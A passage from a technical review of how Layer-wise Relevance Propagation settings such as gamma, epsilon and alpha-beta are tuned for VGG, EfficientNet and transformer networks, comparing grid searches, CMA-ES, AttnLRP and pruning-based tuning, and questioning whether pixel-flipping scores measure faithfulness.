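| Tutorial | Least-relevant-first | gamma 0.14, epsilon 1.0 | 629 |
| Decreasing gamma | Most-relevant-first | gamma 0.14, then 0.04 | 251 |
| Decreasing gamma | Least-relevant-first | gamma 0.07, then 0.07 | 605 |

The tutorial preset, which uses four different rules, beat the preset that uses only the gamma rule above the pixels, by 3% in one removal order and 4% in the other. Bermúdez Schettino calls the visible differences between the best maps negligible. These maps also resembled the one from the published tutorial preset.

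The published values turned out to be reasonable, at least for gamma. The tutorial preset sets both gamma and epsilon to 0.25. With most-relevant-first removal, the thesis gives a good range of 0.1 to 1 for gamma, which includes the published value, and 0.4 to 1 for epsilon, which does not. The search did not score the published preset itself, because 0.25 is not one of the 16 values in the grid. The nearest is 0.27.

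The best epsilon in both removal orders is 1.0, the largest value on the grid, so a larger one might score better still. The grid in the thesis stops at 1.0 because preliminary tests suggested that the scores level off beyond it, in which case a larger epsilon would improve them little. But 1.0 is already large. A neuron whose total equals the layer's quadratic mean loses half its relevance at 1.0, compared with a fifth at the published 0.25.

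When Bermúdez Schettino compared maps of a castle photograph by eye, changing epsilon made almost no visible difference. On a second photograph, gamma had the most noticeable effect. Someone choosing settings by eye would therefore have had little reason to raise epsilon to 1.

For least-relevant-first removal, the best gamma is closest to zero according to the thesis text, because this order mostly tests the negative relevance that gamma suppresses. In the figure with the best maps, however, gamma is small but not zero, at 0.14 for the tutorial preset and 0.07 for both blocks of the other preset. The two results would be compatible if the scores hardly change between zero and 0.14.

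Each gamma on the grid is almost twice the one before it, so "0.27" stands for anything between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. When the removal order changes, the best gamma in the tutorial preset moves from 0.27 to 0.14, which is one step on the grid. In the other preset, the first gamma also moves down one step, from 0.14 to 0.07, but the second moves up one, from 0.04 to 0.07. With 50 images and no margin of error on the areas, a single step may well be chance.

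The random-order control gave the same area for all 256 combinations, so the differences in the other runs come from the maps, not from a fault in the scoring program.

The control can't test whether the best values would hold for other images. All 50 images are of axolotls, and a classifier may recognize an axolotl by features that a castle or a teapot lacks. The thesis includes a run on ten images from random classes, in which the curve fell quickly at the start, as it should, but that run only checked the scoring method and didn't repeat the search.

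### One gamma for each part of the network

Pahde and colleagues tuned more settings at once, but with a coarser grid and a single rule. They tried six gamma values in each of four groups of layers of a VGG-13 with batch normalization, both with and without canonization, which gives the 2,592 configurations counted earlier.

The grid search covered 1,296 combinations of four gamma values, which are hard to plot directly. Each plotted point therefore shows the score with gamma fixed in one group of layers, averaged over all $6^3=216$ combinations of gamma in the other three.

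Average sensitivity, which measures robustness, depended mainly on gamma in the first three convolutional layers, and gamma in other layers had no effect on it. Random logit test scores depended mostly on gamma in the fully connected layers.

Pahde and colleagues don't explain why only the layers near the input matter for robustness, but a likely reason is that these layers determine the final distribution of relevance over the pixels. A slight disturbance changes every pixel a little. In the first layers, where a neuron sums contributions from a few neighbouring pixels, this can move a sum close to zero or away from it, and with gamma at 0 the pixels' shares of relevance then change drastically. In later layers of a trained network, such disturbances have little effect, so the relevance coming down from there is already stable.

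High gamma values in the input-side layers were good for faithfulness, localization and sparseness alike. The explanation in the paper is that a higher gamma there gives more weight to positive contributions and makes the map less noisy. It is easy to see how noise would hurt all three scores:

- In pixel flipping, random relevances add up to random amounts within each patch, and the patches end up in the wrong order.
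- Speckle covers the whole image, so much of it lies outside the box around the object.
- Relevance scattered over many pixels is by definition not concentrated on a few.

The thesis on VGG-16 supports this only in part. Some gamma in the input-side layers was again better than none for most-relevant-first removal, which Bermúdez Schettino takes as evidence that the gamma rule improves on LRP-0. But the best value was 0.27, on a grid that ended at 1, while the VGG-13 grid of Pahde and colleagues went up to 10. The thesis also kept the box rule for the pixels, whereas Pahde and colleagues included the first convolutional layer in the group they tuned. These differences make "high" in one search hard to compare with 0.27 in the other.

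Canonization strongly affected which gamma in the input-side layers was best for faithfulness. Someone who tunes gamma on a network with separate batch normalization and then canonizes the network, or uses software that canonizes it automatically, will probably need to tune gamma again.

The paper doesn't explain the effect, but a small example suggests a reason. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −4, which sum to −1, and the batch normalization after it adds 2. The result is 1, so the neuron is active and has relevance to pass on, say 1. If that relevance passes through the normalization layer unchanged, the rule divides it by the neuron's total from before normalization. At gamma 0 that total is −1, so the first input gets −3 and the second gets 4. The input that raised the neuron's activation therefore receives negative relevance. At gamma 1/3 the denominator is zero and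 the rule is undefined. At gamma 1 the inputs get 3 and −2, which have the correct signs.

Canonization folds the added 2 into the neuron's bias. If the bias counts towards the total, the total is now 1. At gamma 0, the inputs then get 3 and −4, which have the right signs, and the bias absorbs the remaining 2. In this neuron, a small gamma therefore does much more damage before canonization than after it. It is a guess whether this happens often enough in VGG-13 to change the best gamma, and an implementation that treats negative totals separately would avoid the problem.

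The paper also reports the layer groups inconsistently. In the text, the three groups are convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, but in the caption of the figure with the best and worst maps they are 1–4, 5–10 and 10–13. The caption puts layer 10 in two groups and goes up to layer 13, although VGG-13 has only ten convolutional layers. VGG-16 has thirteen, so the caption may be left over from an experiment with that network. The grouping in the text fits VGG-13, but anyone who wants to reuse the values in the figure has to guess which layers they belong to.

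### Different scores, different settings

Pahde and colleagues identified the best and worst configurations for faithfulness, localization and sparseness, and drew their maps for three photographs. Each score had a different best configuration, and the maps were visibly different. All three best configurations used a high gamma near the input but differed in the other layers.

The same thing happened with fixed presets, for which the paper gives exact numbers. The next table shows results for canonized VGG-16 on ImageNet, with up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. One preset, Excitation Backprop, is equivalent to alpha 1, beta 0 in every layer. The other two use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

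| Preset | AOPC | Rank Accuracy | Mass Accuracy | Sparseness | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation Backprop | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0, with epsilon | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1, with epsilon | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.34 |

Alpha 2, beta 1 has the sparsest maps and the highest Mass Accuracy, but also the least robust maps and the lowest Rank Accuracy. Both accuracy scores measure localization using the same boxes, so even deciding to tune for localization doesn't settle which setting to use. Faithfulness scores don't distinguish the two presets with epsilon.

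These rankings are fairly stable across datasets. Pahde and colleagues also scored the presets on Pascal VOC and on MS COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, after training VGG-16 further on each. The absolute values were very different, with Mass Accuracies of 0.26 to 0.39 on MS COCO, but for every score in the table, a preset that was best or tied for best on ImageNet was also best on the other two datasets.

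Settings that work well on VGG networks don't carry over to other kinds of network. EfficientNets are compact image classifiers with a more complicated layout than VGG. On the smallest, EfficientNet-B0, alpha 2, beta 1 had the highest AOPC of the three presets without canonization (0.29). With canonization it had the lowest (0.20), and alpha 1, beta 0 with epsilon had the highest (0.30). On the larger EfficientNet-B4, canonization alone moved alpha 1, beta 0 with epsilon from the lowest AOPC (0.13) to the highest (0.24). Pahde and colleagues conclude that alpha 2, beta 1 is a poor choice for EfficientNets. Neither grid search included an EfficientNet, and gamma values tuned on a VGG network may suit one no better than alpha 2, beta 1 did.

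The thesis found a similar but milder disagreement within a single score: the best values differed depending on whether the most or the least relevant patches were removed first. Bermúdez Schettino concludes that no global optimum exists and that the best settings depend on the metric. The search on VGG-13 is stronger evidence for this because it compared several kinds of scores. In the thesis, the best values differed by only one step on the grid, and the maps looked the same.

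### Averages that hide the best combination

The plots for VGG-13 show which gamma is best for one group of layers when the others are set at random. A user wants the best combination, which may use a different gamma for that group.

The CaffeNet results from Kohlbrenner and colleagues happen to show this, because their four composites form a complete grid of two settings with two values each. These are the weighted ratios, with averages added:

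| | No flat rule | Flat rule at the pixels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 1 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.63 |
| Alpha 2 | 2.48 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| Average | 2.57 | 2.66 | |

The best of the four combinations is alpha 2 with the flat rule, which has a ratio of 2.72. On average, alpha 1 is better than alpha 2 and the flat rule is better than no flat rule, but alpha 1 with the flat rule ranks third, at 2.60. The averages don't identify the best combination because the two settings interact. The flat rule helps a lot with alpha 2 but does slight harm with alpha 1.

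An average over 216 combinations can hide much more than an average over two, and it includes many configurations that nobody would use, such as gamma 0 in the input-side layers with gamma 10 in the fully connected ones. A flat line in such a plot can mean that gamma doesn't matter in that group of layers, or that it helps in some combinations and hurts about as much in others. Either could explain the finding that gamma above the third convolutional layer has no effect on robustness, though the first is more likely. The best and worst configurations that Pahde and colleagues drew as maps avoid this problem because they come from the full grid.

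One contour plot in the thesis shows the area for every pair of values, so interactions between the two tuned settings are visible. Those settings could also interact with the ones that stayed fixed. For example, in the preset with decreasing gamma, the search kept gamma at 0.5 in the layers just above the pixels, and the best values for the two blocks above might change if it were 0.25.

### No held-out images

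Neither study reports scores on held-out images. The thesis reports areas for the same 50 axolotl photographs used to choose the best of 256 combinations. Pahde and colleagues don't say how many images their grid search used or describe a separate set for scoring the winning configurations.

The best score in a grid search is partly due to luck. If all 256 combinations were equally good and their average scores differed only by independent chance, the best score would still be about 2.8 standard errors better than its true value. The real effect is smaller because every combination runs on the same images and neighbouring combinations give almost the same maps, so their errors mostly cancel in a comparison. But the two tuned presets in the thesis differ by only 3% to 4%, and without a second set of images it is impossible to tell how much of that difference would remain.

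Testing the tuned values on held-out images would have taken only a run or two more after the grid of 256 combinations, and ImageNet has 999 other classes to draw images from. The test would have shown whether those values beat the published presets on new images, which users would most like to know. The comparison of fixed presets on three datasets comes closest to such a test, but it covers only settings that nobody had tuned.

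Neither search varied alpha and beta, the rule at the pixels, or the layer at which one rule replaces another. Pahde and colleagues say their grid was meant to show that the settings matter, and suggest random search or evolutionary algorithms for covering more of the possibilities.

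## What do wider automated searches add?

A grid search tests only the values on the grid, and a grid with a separate value for every layer is far too large to run. Pahde and colleagues had suggested using evolutionary algorithms instead, and Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) ran one on VGG-16 in *EVO-LRP*. Other researchers tuned LRP for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, or to find parts of a network they could delete.

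### How CMA-ES searches

Zhang and colleagues used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a general method for tuning a list of numbers when there is a score but no gradient. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the possible settings and improves it in rounds, called generations. With one value per layer of VGG-16, a setting is a list of 16 numbers. One generation runs as follows:

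1. The program draws a number of candidate settings, the population, around the current centre $m$. Each candidate is $x_i=m+\sigma y_i$, where $\sigma$ is the step size and $y_i$ is a random vector from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $C$. This matrix records how widely each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together.
2. It computes relevance maps for a batch of images with every candidate and averages their scores.
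3. It ranks the candidates and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. It reshapes the distribution by mixing into $C$ the directions in which the best candidates lay from the old centre, $C\leftarrow(1-c)\,C+c\sum_i w_i\,y_i y_i^{\top}$, where the $w_i$ are the weights from step 3 and $c$ is a small learning rate. The full algorithm adds a term for the direction in which the centre has travelled over several generations.
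5. It lengthens the step size if the centre keeps moving the same way, and shortens it if successive moves cancel out.

Suppose the search tunes alpha in two layers, the centre is at (1.5, 1.5), and the two best candidates are (1.2, 1.9) and (1.9, 1.1). With equal weights, the centre barely moves, to (1.55, 1.5). But both candidates pair a high alpha in one layer with a low alpha in the other, so the covariance becomes negative and the next generation contains more such pairs. Averaging over one setting at a time, as in the plots for VGG-13, would not show this pattern.

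CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the size of the score doesn't matter, as long as better maps get better scores.

### Sixteen values on VGG-16

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, every layer uses the same rule but has its own parameter value. They searched alpha values from 1 upwards for the alpha-beta rule and epsilon values between 0 and 1 for the epsilon rule. A run tested 100 candidates per generation for up to 300 generations, or up to 30,000 settings. They scored the settings on a batch of 64 random ImageNet images, so a full run computes about 1.9 million maps, plus extra ones for average sensitivity, and needs only one graphics card.

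The search optimized faithfulness correlation, sparseness or average sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues compared the result with untuned LRP-0 and three other explanation methods, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the image and fits a linear model to the changes in the output. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the last convolutional layer's feature maps, which gives a coarse heatmap.

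| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Epsilon, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| GradCAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuned alpha-beta "consistently surpassed baselines across all metrics". That is true of sparseness and average sensitivity. LIME has a higher mean faithfulness, though its score varies much more from image to image (a standard deviation of 2.07, against 0.11 for tuned alpha-beta).

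The epsilon row is odd because tuned epsilon has a lower faithfulness than LRP-0, 0.058 against 0.086. LRP-0 is the epsilon rule with epsilon at zero, and the search could set epsilon arbitrarily close to zero in every layer, so a search for faithfulness should end up no worse than LRP-0, at least on its own 64 images. Perhaps the search stopped short of the best values, or the gain on the 64 images didn't carry over to others. The comparison methods also ran in a separate software library, Captum, which may handle some steps differently. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as limited gains in faithfulness, although the score fell.

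### Scores that don't fit their formulas

Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but report values of 1.46 and 2.24, so their table must hold some other quantity. It could be a covariance, which becomes a correlation when divided by the standard deviations of both variables. A search could raise a covariance just by making the relevances larger. For the worked neuron with contributions 3, −1 and 1, the covariance between relevance and the drop in output is 2.7 for LRP-0, 5.0 for alpha 2 and 8.5 for alpha 3, while the correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.99. With no upper limit on alpha, larger values would keep raising such a score. The covariance explanation is only a guess, and the low average sensitivity of the tuned maps counts against it unless the program rescaled the maps before measuring sensitivity.

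Taking the absolute value of the correlation creates a separate problem, because a map with every sign reversed gets the same score. Zhang and colleagues correlate relevance with the class score that remains after masking, not with the drop, so a good map has a strongly negative correlation. The absolute value makes it positive. In the two-neuron network from the section on scores, alpha 1, beta 0 had a correlation of −0.38 when single inputs were masked, which would count as 0.38 if the absolute value were taken.

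The printed formula for sparseness is

$$\mathrm{SP}=\frac{\sum_i |R_i|}{\lVert R\rVert_2}$$

The printed formula gives 1 for a map with all its relevance on one pixel and 224 for a map that spreads relevance evenly over 224 × 224 pixels. It therefore falls as a map gets sparser, and it can't go below 1. All the reported values lie between 0.245 and 0.723, so the program probably computed something like the Gini index instead, which rises with sparsity and lies between 0 and 1. If the search had maximized the printed formula, it would have spread the relevance over the whole image.

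Average sensitivity has a smaller mismatch between its stated range and its formula. Zhang and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, but their formula is a plain distance between maps with no upper limit, and LRP-0 scores 1.16. It isn't clear whether they divided out the scale of the maps first, as Pahde and colleagues did.

### Compared with what, and on which images?

The only LRP baseline is LRP-0, which had the worst localization of the LRP settings that Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared on VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues didn't score the tutorial preset, or alpha 1, beta 0 in every layer. Scoring either one would have shown how much the 30,000 evaluations improve on simply picking a better rule. Even a score for the starting point of the alpha-beta search would have helped, since it is an untuned alpha-beta map.

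Published presets might do well. Pahde and colleagues measured a sparseness of 0.84 on a canonized VGG-16, using alpha 2, beta 1 with epsilon in the fully connected layers. The search reached 0.67 for alpha-beta. The two numbers may not be comparable, because the groups may have merged colour channels or computed sparseness differently, but the gap is large enough that the lack of a preset baseline matters.

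A search this wide can also overfit the images used for tuning. If the settings' scores differed only by independent chance, the best of 30,000 would be about four standard errors too high, compared with 2.8 for the best of the 256 combinations in the thesis. Zhang and colleagues tuned on 64 images and report averages from ImageNet's validation set. If they scored all 50,000 images in that set, the 64 tuning images could hardly have affected the result. But they don't say how many images they scored or whether the tuning images came from the same set.

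### One setting or three?

The row for tuned alpha-beta probably combines three settings, one for each score, because Zhang and colleagues describe maps from settings "optimized individually" for faithfulness, sensitivity or sparseness. The row therefore probably doesn't show that any single setting does well on all three. A user has to pick one setting, and the table doesn't show how the one tuned for sparseness does on faithfulness.

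Zhang and colleagues partly address this with two-objective runs. These use a variant of CMA-ES that keeps the Pareto front, meaning every setting that no other setting beats on both scores. They then chose the most balanced setting from the front.

| Alpha-beta search | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score at a time | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Faithfulness and sparseness | 1.44 | 0.672 | not reported |
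| Faithfulness and sensitivity | 1.44 | not reported | 0.273 |
| Sparseness and sensitivity | not reported | 0.672 | 0.273 |

For each pair of scores, one setting does practically as well on both as two separate settings do. This is good evidence that the scores don't conflict much within the alpha-beta rule. But three different settings could each satisfy a different pair, so it doesn't show that one setting does well on all three. Filling in the three missing numbers would settle whether one does.

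The result also seems at odds with the comparison of presets on VGG-16, where the sparsest preset was the least robust. Tuning alpha separately in each layer may let the search avoid this trade-off between sparsity and robustness. The discrepancy may also come from differences in how the scores were computed.

The maps differ more than the scores. Tuning for sparseness gave maps that trace the outlines of objects, with sharp positive and negative edges, while tuning for faithfulness or sensitivity gave broad regions. Zhang and colleagues added the three maps together and found the combined map sharper and less noisy than the baselines. They judged this by eye and report no scores for the combined map.

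Zhang and colleagues tried letting layers use different rule types, and separately tried one value for all layers, but neither version consistently beat a uniform rule with a separate value per layer. They give no numbers for these runs and attribute the outcome to the size of the search and the compute it needs. A search over mixed rules includes every uniform rule as a special case, so its best setting can't be worse on the tuning images, and a worse result means the search failed to find that setting. CMA-ES is poorly suited to choosing rule types because it samples from a continuous distribution, and there is no natural halfway point between epsilon and alpha-beta. The result is therefore weak evidence against composites.

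### Transformers

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or image patches, and its attention layers let each token collect information from the others. An attention layer computes weights $A=\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})$ and outputs $O=AV$. The network computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the tokens, and $d_k$ is a fixed size. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The LRP rules described so far divide up a sum of activations times fixed weights, but in attention both factors of $AV$ depend on the input, and the softmax isn't a sum of contributions.

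Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for both operations. For the product, each factor gets half of the relevance. Applying the epsilon rule to both factors without halving would pass on twice as much relevance as came in. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, where $R'_i$ is the relevance that arrives at output $i$, the rule is

$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

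A softmax with inputs 1 and 0 has outputs 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives, all of it at the first output, the first input gets 0.27 and the second gets nothing. The other 0.73 goes to a built-in constant, because a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. CP-LRP, an older method by Ali and colleagues (2022), avoids the softmax by treating $A$ as constant and sending all relevance through $V$.

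Gamma needs tuning, whereas the only number in these rules is a tiny epsilon that prevents division by zero. Achtibat and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gives noisy maps for vision transformers but not for language models, possibly because text consists of discrete pieces. They therefore use plain epsilon for language models and apply the gamma rule to the convolutional and linear layers of vision transformers. They list the need to tune gamma for each model and dataset among the method's limitations. Zhang and colleagues describe their tuning as a grid search.

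Their gamma rule also depends on the sign of a neuron's total. If the total is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead of the positive ones. In the earlier example of a neuron with contributions 3 and −4, the ordinary rule divides by zero when gamma is 1/3. The sign-dependent rule's denominator is $-1-4\gamma$, which is never zero for a positive gamma.

The faithfulness score was the area between the pixel-flipping curves for the two removal orders, and a larger area meant a more faithful explanation. The test used 3,200 random ImageNet images for ViT-B-16, a common vision transformer, and 4,000 text samples for LLaMa 2-7b, a language model.

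| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma | 6.06 | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

On the vision transformer, replacing epsilon with gamma in CP-LRP raises the score by 3.53, and the new attention rules add only another 0.13. Someone comparing AttnLRP only with the original CP-LRP would have credited the attention rules with the whole improvement. Achtibat and colleagues avoided this by giving the older method their gamma rule, and they also tuned several of the competing methods on a subset of the data. On the language model, where there was no gamma to tune, the new rules alone raise the score from 7.85 to 10.93. The table has no row with an untuned gamma, so it doesn't show how much of the gain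 on images depends on gamma's exact value.

A later paper, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), applies the epsilon version to a transformer that forecasts time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples to estimate which inputs drive the forecast. The implementation multiplies the input by a modified gradient. This takes one backward pass and equals the epsilon rule up to a rescaling in each layer.

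Software differences can matter as much as settings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the other main component, the multilayer perceptrons (layers of weights with a nonlinearity). Tuning epsilon or gamma can't make up for that omission. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes an algorithm that follows the graph of elementary operations a deep learning library records during the forward pass, so it doesn't need separate code for each architecture.

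### Taking settings from the model

Some models don't require a search. Distance-based classifiers, such as support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, label an input by how close it lies to stored examples, and a scale parameter controls how fast an example's influence fades with distance. Work from 2025 derives the LRP settings for such classifiers from their scale parameters, without tuning images or a quality score.

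An ordinary ReLU network has no such parameter, but the size of a layer's totals can play the same role for epsilon. In a network without biases, multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But the total of the neuron in the worked example rises from 3 to 30, so an unscaled epsilon of 1 absorbs 1/31 of the relevance instead of 1/4. If epsilon is a multiple of the quadratic mean of the layer's totals, as in the tutorial implementation, both versions of the network get the same map. Gamma does not have this problem because it multiplies contributions instead of being added to them.

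This makes epsilon comparable between layers and networks, but someone still has to choose the multiple.

### Tuning for pruning

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used relevance computed with the alpha 1, beta 0 rule to decide which parts to delete. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, searched for the LRP settings that make this method work best.

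Their procedure computes relevance for a few reference images and adds it up for each component, such as a convolutional filter or an attention head. It averages the result over the images, then deletes the components with the least relevance first and measures the network's accuracy as it goes. The score is the average accuracy over $m=20$ pruning rates, from 0% to 95% of the components:

$$A_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\mathrm{accuracy}\big(\text{network pruned at rate } i/m\big)$$

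Hatefi and colleagues split each network into four parts: the first quarter of the hidden layers, the middle half, the last quarter, and the fully connected layers at the end. The search chose a rule for each part and, for transformers, a rule for the softmax. The values inside the rules stayed fixed, with epsilon at $10^{-6}$ and gamma at 0.25. The search could also rank components by relevance or by its absolute value. Ranking by absolute value deletes components with relevance near zero before those with strongly negative relevance.

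They searched in two stages, starting with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses its predicted scores for untried settings to pick the next one. This let them discard 50% to 90% of the options, and a grid search then covered the rest. Unlike CMA-ES in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, this search handled rule types without trouble. It helped that the search had only four parts and no continuous values.

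All the networks were trained on ImageNet. The convolutional networks have few spare filters when they must recognize all 1,000 classes, so Hatefi and colleagues limited the task to three classes. They used ten reference images per class from the training set and repeated the task with 20 random seeds. The table shows $A_{\mathrm{PR}}$, where higher is better.

| Network and parts | Tuned | "Faithful" composite | Alpha 1, beta 0 | Integrated Gradients | Random |
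|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization, filters | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B-16, neurons in linear layers | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

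The tuned settings do better than alpha 1, beta 0, the rule that Yeom and colleagues used, but the gain varies by network. On VGG-16, 26% of the filters can be removed with the tuned settings while the network keeps 95% of its original accuracy, compared with 21% under alpha 1, beta 0. On ResNet-18 the figures are 41% and 18%. Hatefi and colleagues give a margin of 3 points either way. For attention heads, alpha 1, beta 0 did slightly worse than deleting heads at random. The percentages for the vision transformer are unreliable, because the paper gives 57% for linear layers and 66% for attention heads in one place and the reverse in another.

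For three of the four convolutional networks, the search chose epsilon at $10^{-6}$ in every layer, which is practically LRP-0. For ResNet-18, it chose alpha 2, beta 1 in the fully connected layer and epsilon everywhere else. On the vision transformer, plain epsilon matched the tuned composite on attention heads, at 0.85, but scored 0.83 against 0.87 on linear layers. The search therefore mostly showed that a simple setting works, and the gain came from dropping alpha 1, beta 0. Settings were scored on ImageNet's validation images, and no further set is described for the final comparison, but there is little room for overfitting when a search ends at the plainest rule.

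On VGG-16, changing whether to rank by absolute relevance moved the score by 0.120, more than changing the rule in any one part of the network did (at most 0.075).

LRP-0 does very well here even though its pixel-level relevance is noisy. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that relevance is less noisy in the layers inside the network, and that summing it over a whole filter cancels much of the remaining noise. Averaging over reference images should cancel more.

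They also conclude that composites made for faithful heatmaps work well for pruning convolutional networks, but the baseline behind this conclusion is doubtful. They describe the composite of Kohlbrenner and colleagues as alpha 1, beta 0 in the fully connected layers and epsilon in all the others. Kohlbrenner and colleagues did the reverse, using epsilon near the output and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. If the experiment followed the description, the "faithful" composite differed from the tuned one only in the fully connected layers, so their close scores are unsurprising.

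A pruning score tests the relevance of a network's internal components, which heatmap scores can't do. Pruning deletes parts of the network and leaves the images intact, so unlike pixel flipping it needs no filling for removed patches. It also needs no boxes around objects, and it measures accuracy at a given network size, which is useful in itself. However, the pruned network is as unusual as a damaged image because it isn't retrained after the deletions. Because pruning tests only internal components, using relevance averaged over many images, it gives no direct evidence about whether the relevance for a single photograph is on the right pixels.

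On ViT-B-16, settings that did well for pruning did badly for heatmaps, and vice versa. The composite that Achtibat and colleagues designed for faithful heatmaps, with gamma 0.25 in the convolutional layer and 0.05 in the linear layers, scored 0.78 when used to prune attention heads, barely above random deletion. Hatefi and colleagues then drew heatmaps with their best pruning composite and tested them by replacing parts of about 1,000 ImageNet images in 100 steps. These heatmaps were noisier and less faithful than those from the composite of Achtibat and colleagues.

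## Does a higher score mean a more faithful map?

Hatefi and colleagues concluded that their best pruning settings gave poor heatmaps, based on the heatmaps' low scores in tests that replaced parts of the images. Like most of the results so far, this conclusion holds only if the score measures faithfulness.

There is a good argument that a higher pixel-flipping score means a more faithful map. Pixel flipping checks the map against the network's output as regions of the image are removed, whereas a person judging a map of a castle compares it with their own idea of a castle. Formal rules such as conservation can't replace this test. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that a map with the same relevance on every pixel is useless, even though it satisfies conservation and two other formal requirements.

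A search with pixel flipping can also find settings that nobody would choose by eye. One example is the epsilon of 1.0 in Bermúdez Schettino's thesis, where changing epsilon barely altered how the map looked.

Arras and colleagues suggest comparing pixel-flipping scores with the scores of a random order and of the best order found by brute-force search. Three inputs have only six possible orders, but an image cut into 784 patches has far too many to search, so nobody knows how close the best tuned setting comes to the maximum score.

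They also point out that LRP explains the score the network gave to an intact image, while pixel flipping records how the score changes when the image does. Suppose a network recognizes a car by its headlights and one headlight is enough. Both count towards the score, but covering only one changes nothing. Pixel flipping goes on to cover the other one, so the score eventually drops, but a faithfulness correlation that removes one input at a time misses the effect of both.

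### Damage that counts as evidence

Networks train on whole photographs, so when the class score falls during pixel flipping, the cause may be the loss of something the network used, or only that the blurred or painted-over image looks unlike the training images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes this ambiguity as one of the method's most serious flaws. To demonstrate it, the study adds a random-noise case to a comparison of six explanation methods, including Excitation Backprop. It attributes the falling score both to the information in the removed pixels and to the unnatural effect of removing isolated pixels.

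LRP settings differ in how scattered their maps are, and this can bias tuning. With gamma near zero, the most relevant pixels are speckled all over the image, and removing them leaves hundreds of small holes. With a large gamma, they form connected areas, and removing them leaves a few big holes. If small holes confuse the network more, a search that scores maps by removing single pixels will favour a low gamma even if its maps are no more faithful. Flipping 8 × 8 patches reduces the problem because every setting then removes squares of the same size, though the squares can still lie close together or far apart. Damage that is the same for all settings doesn't change their ranking, because it lowers all the scores equally.

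Replacing removed pixels more gently also helps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, filled removed pixels by inpainting and compared Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell fastest at first and then levelled off. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network while the object stays in view, and reports that occlusion and LRP avoid this problem. But a search over settings ignores the shape of the curve, so averaging over only the first few steps would have made Integrated Gradients look the best of the three.

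In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy called "remove and retrain", which deletes the most relevant pixels from every training image, trains a new network on the damaged images so that they are familiar to it, and measures how much accuracy drops. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it needs a lot of computation and can't assess a single map. Arras and colleagues object that the retrained network is no longer the one whose decisions the map explains. Hooker and colleagues also found Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, another gradient-based method, no better than random, whereas both did well in the synthetic scenes of Arras and colleagues.

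*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds so that researchers can remove a single body part without damaging the image, as covering a patch of pixels would. This isn't possible with photographs, so the approach can test an explanation method but can't supply a score for tuning LRP on ImageNet.

### Two LRP settings that trade places

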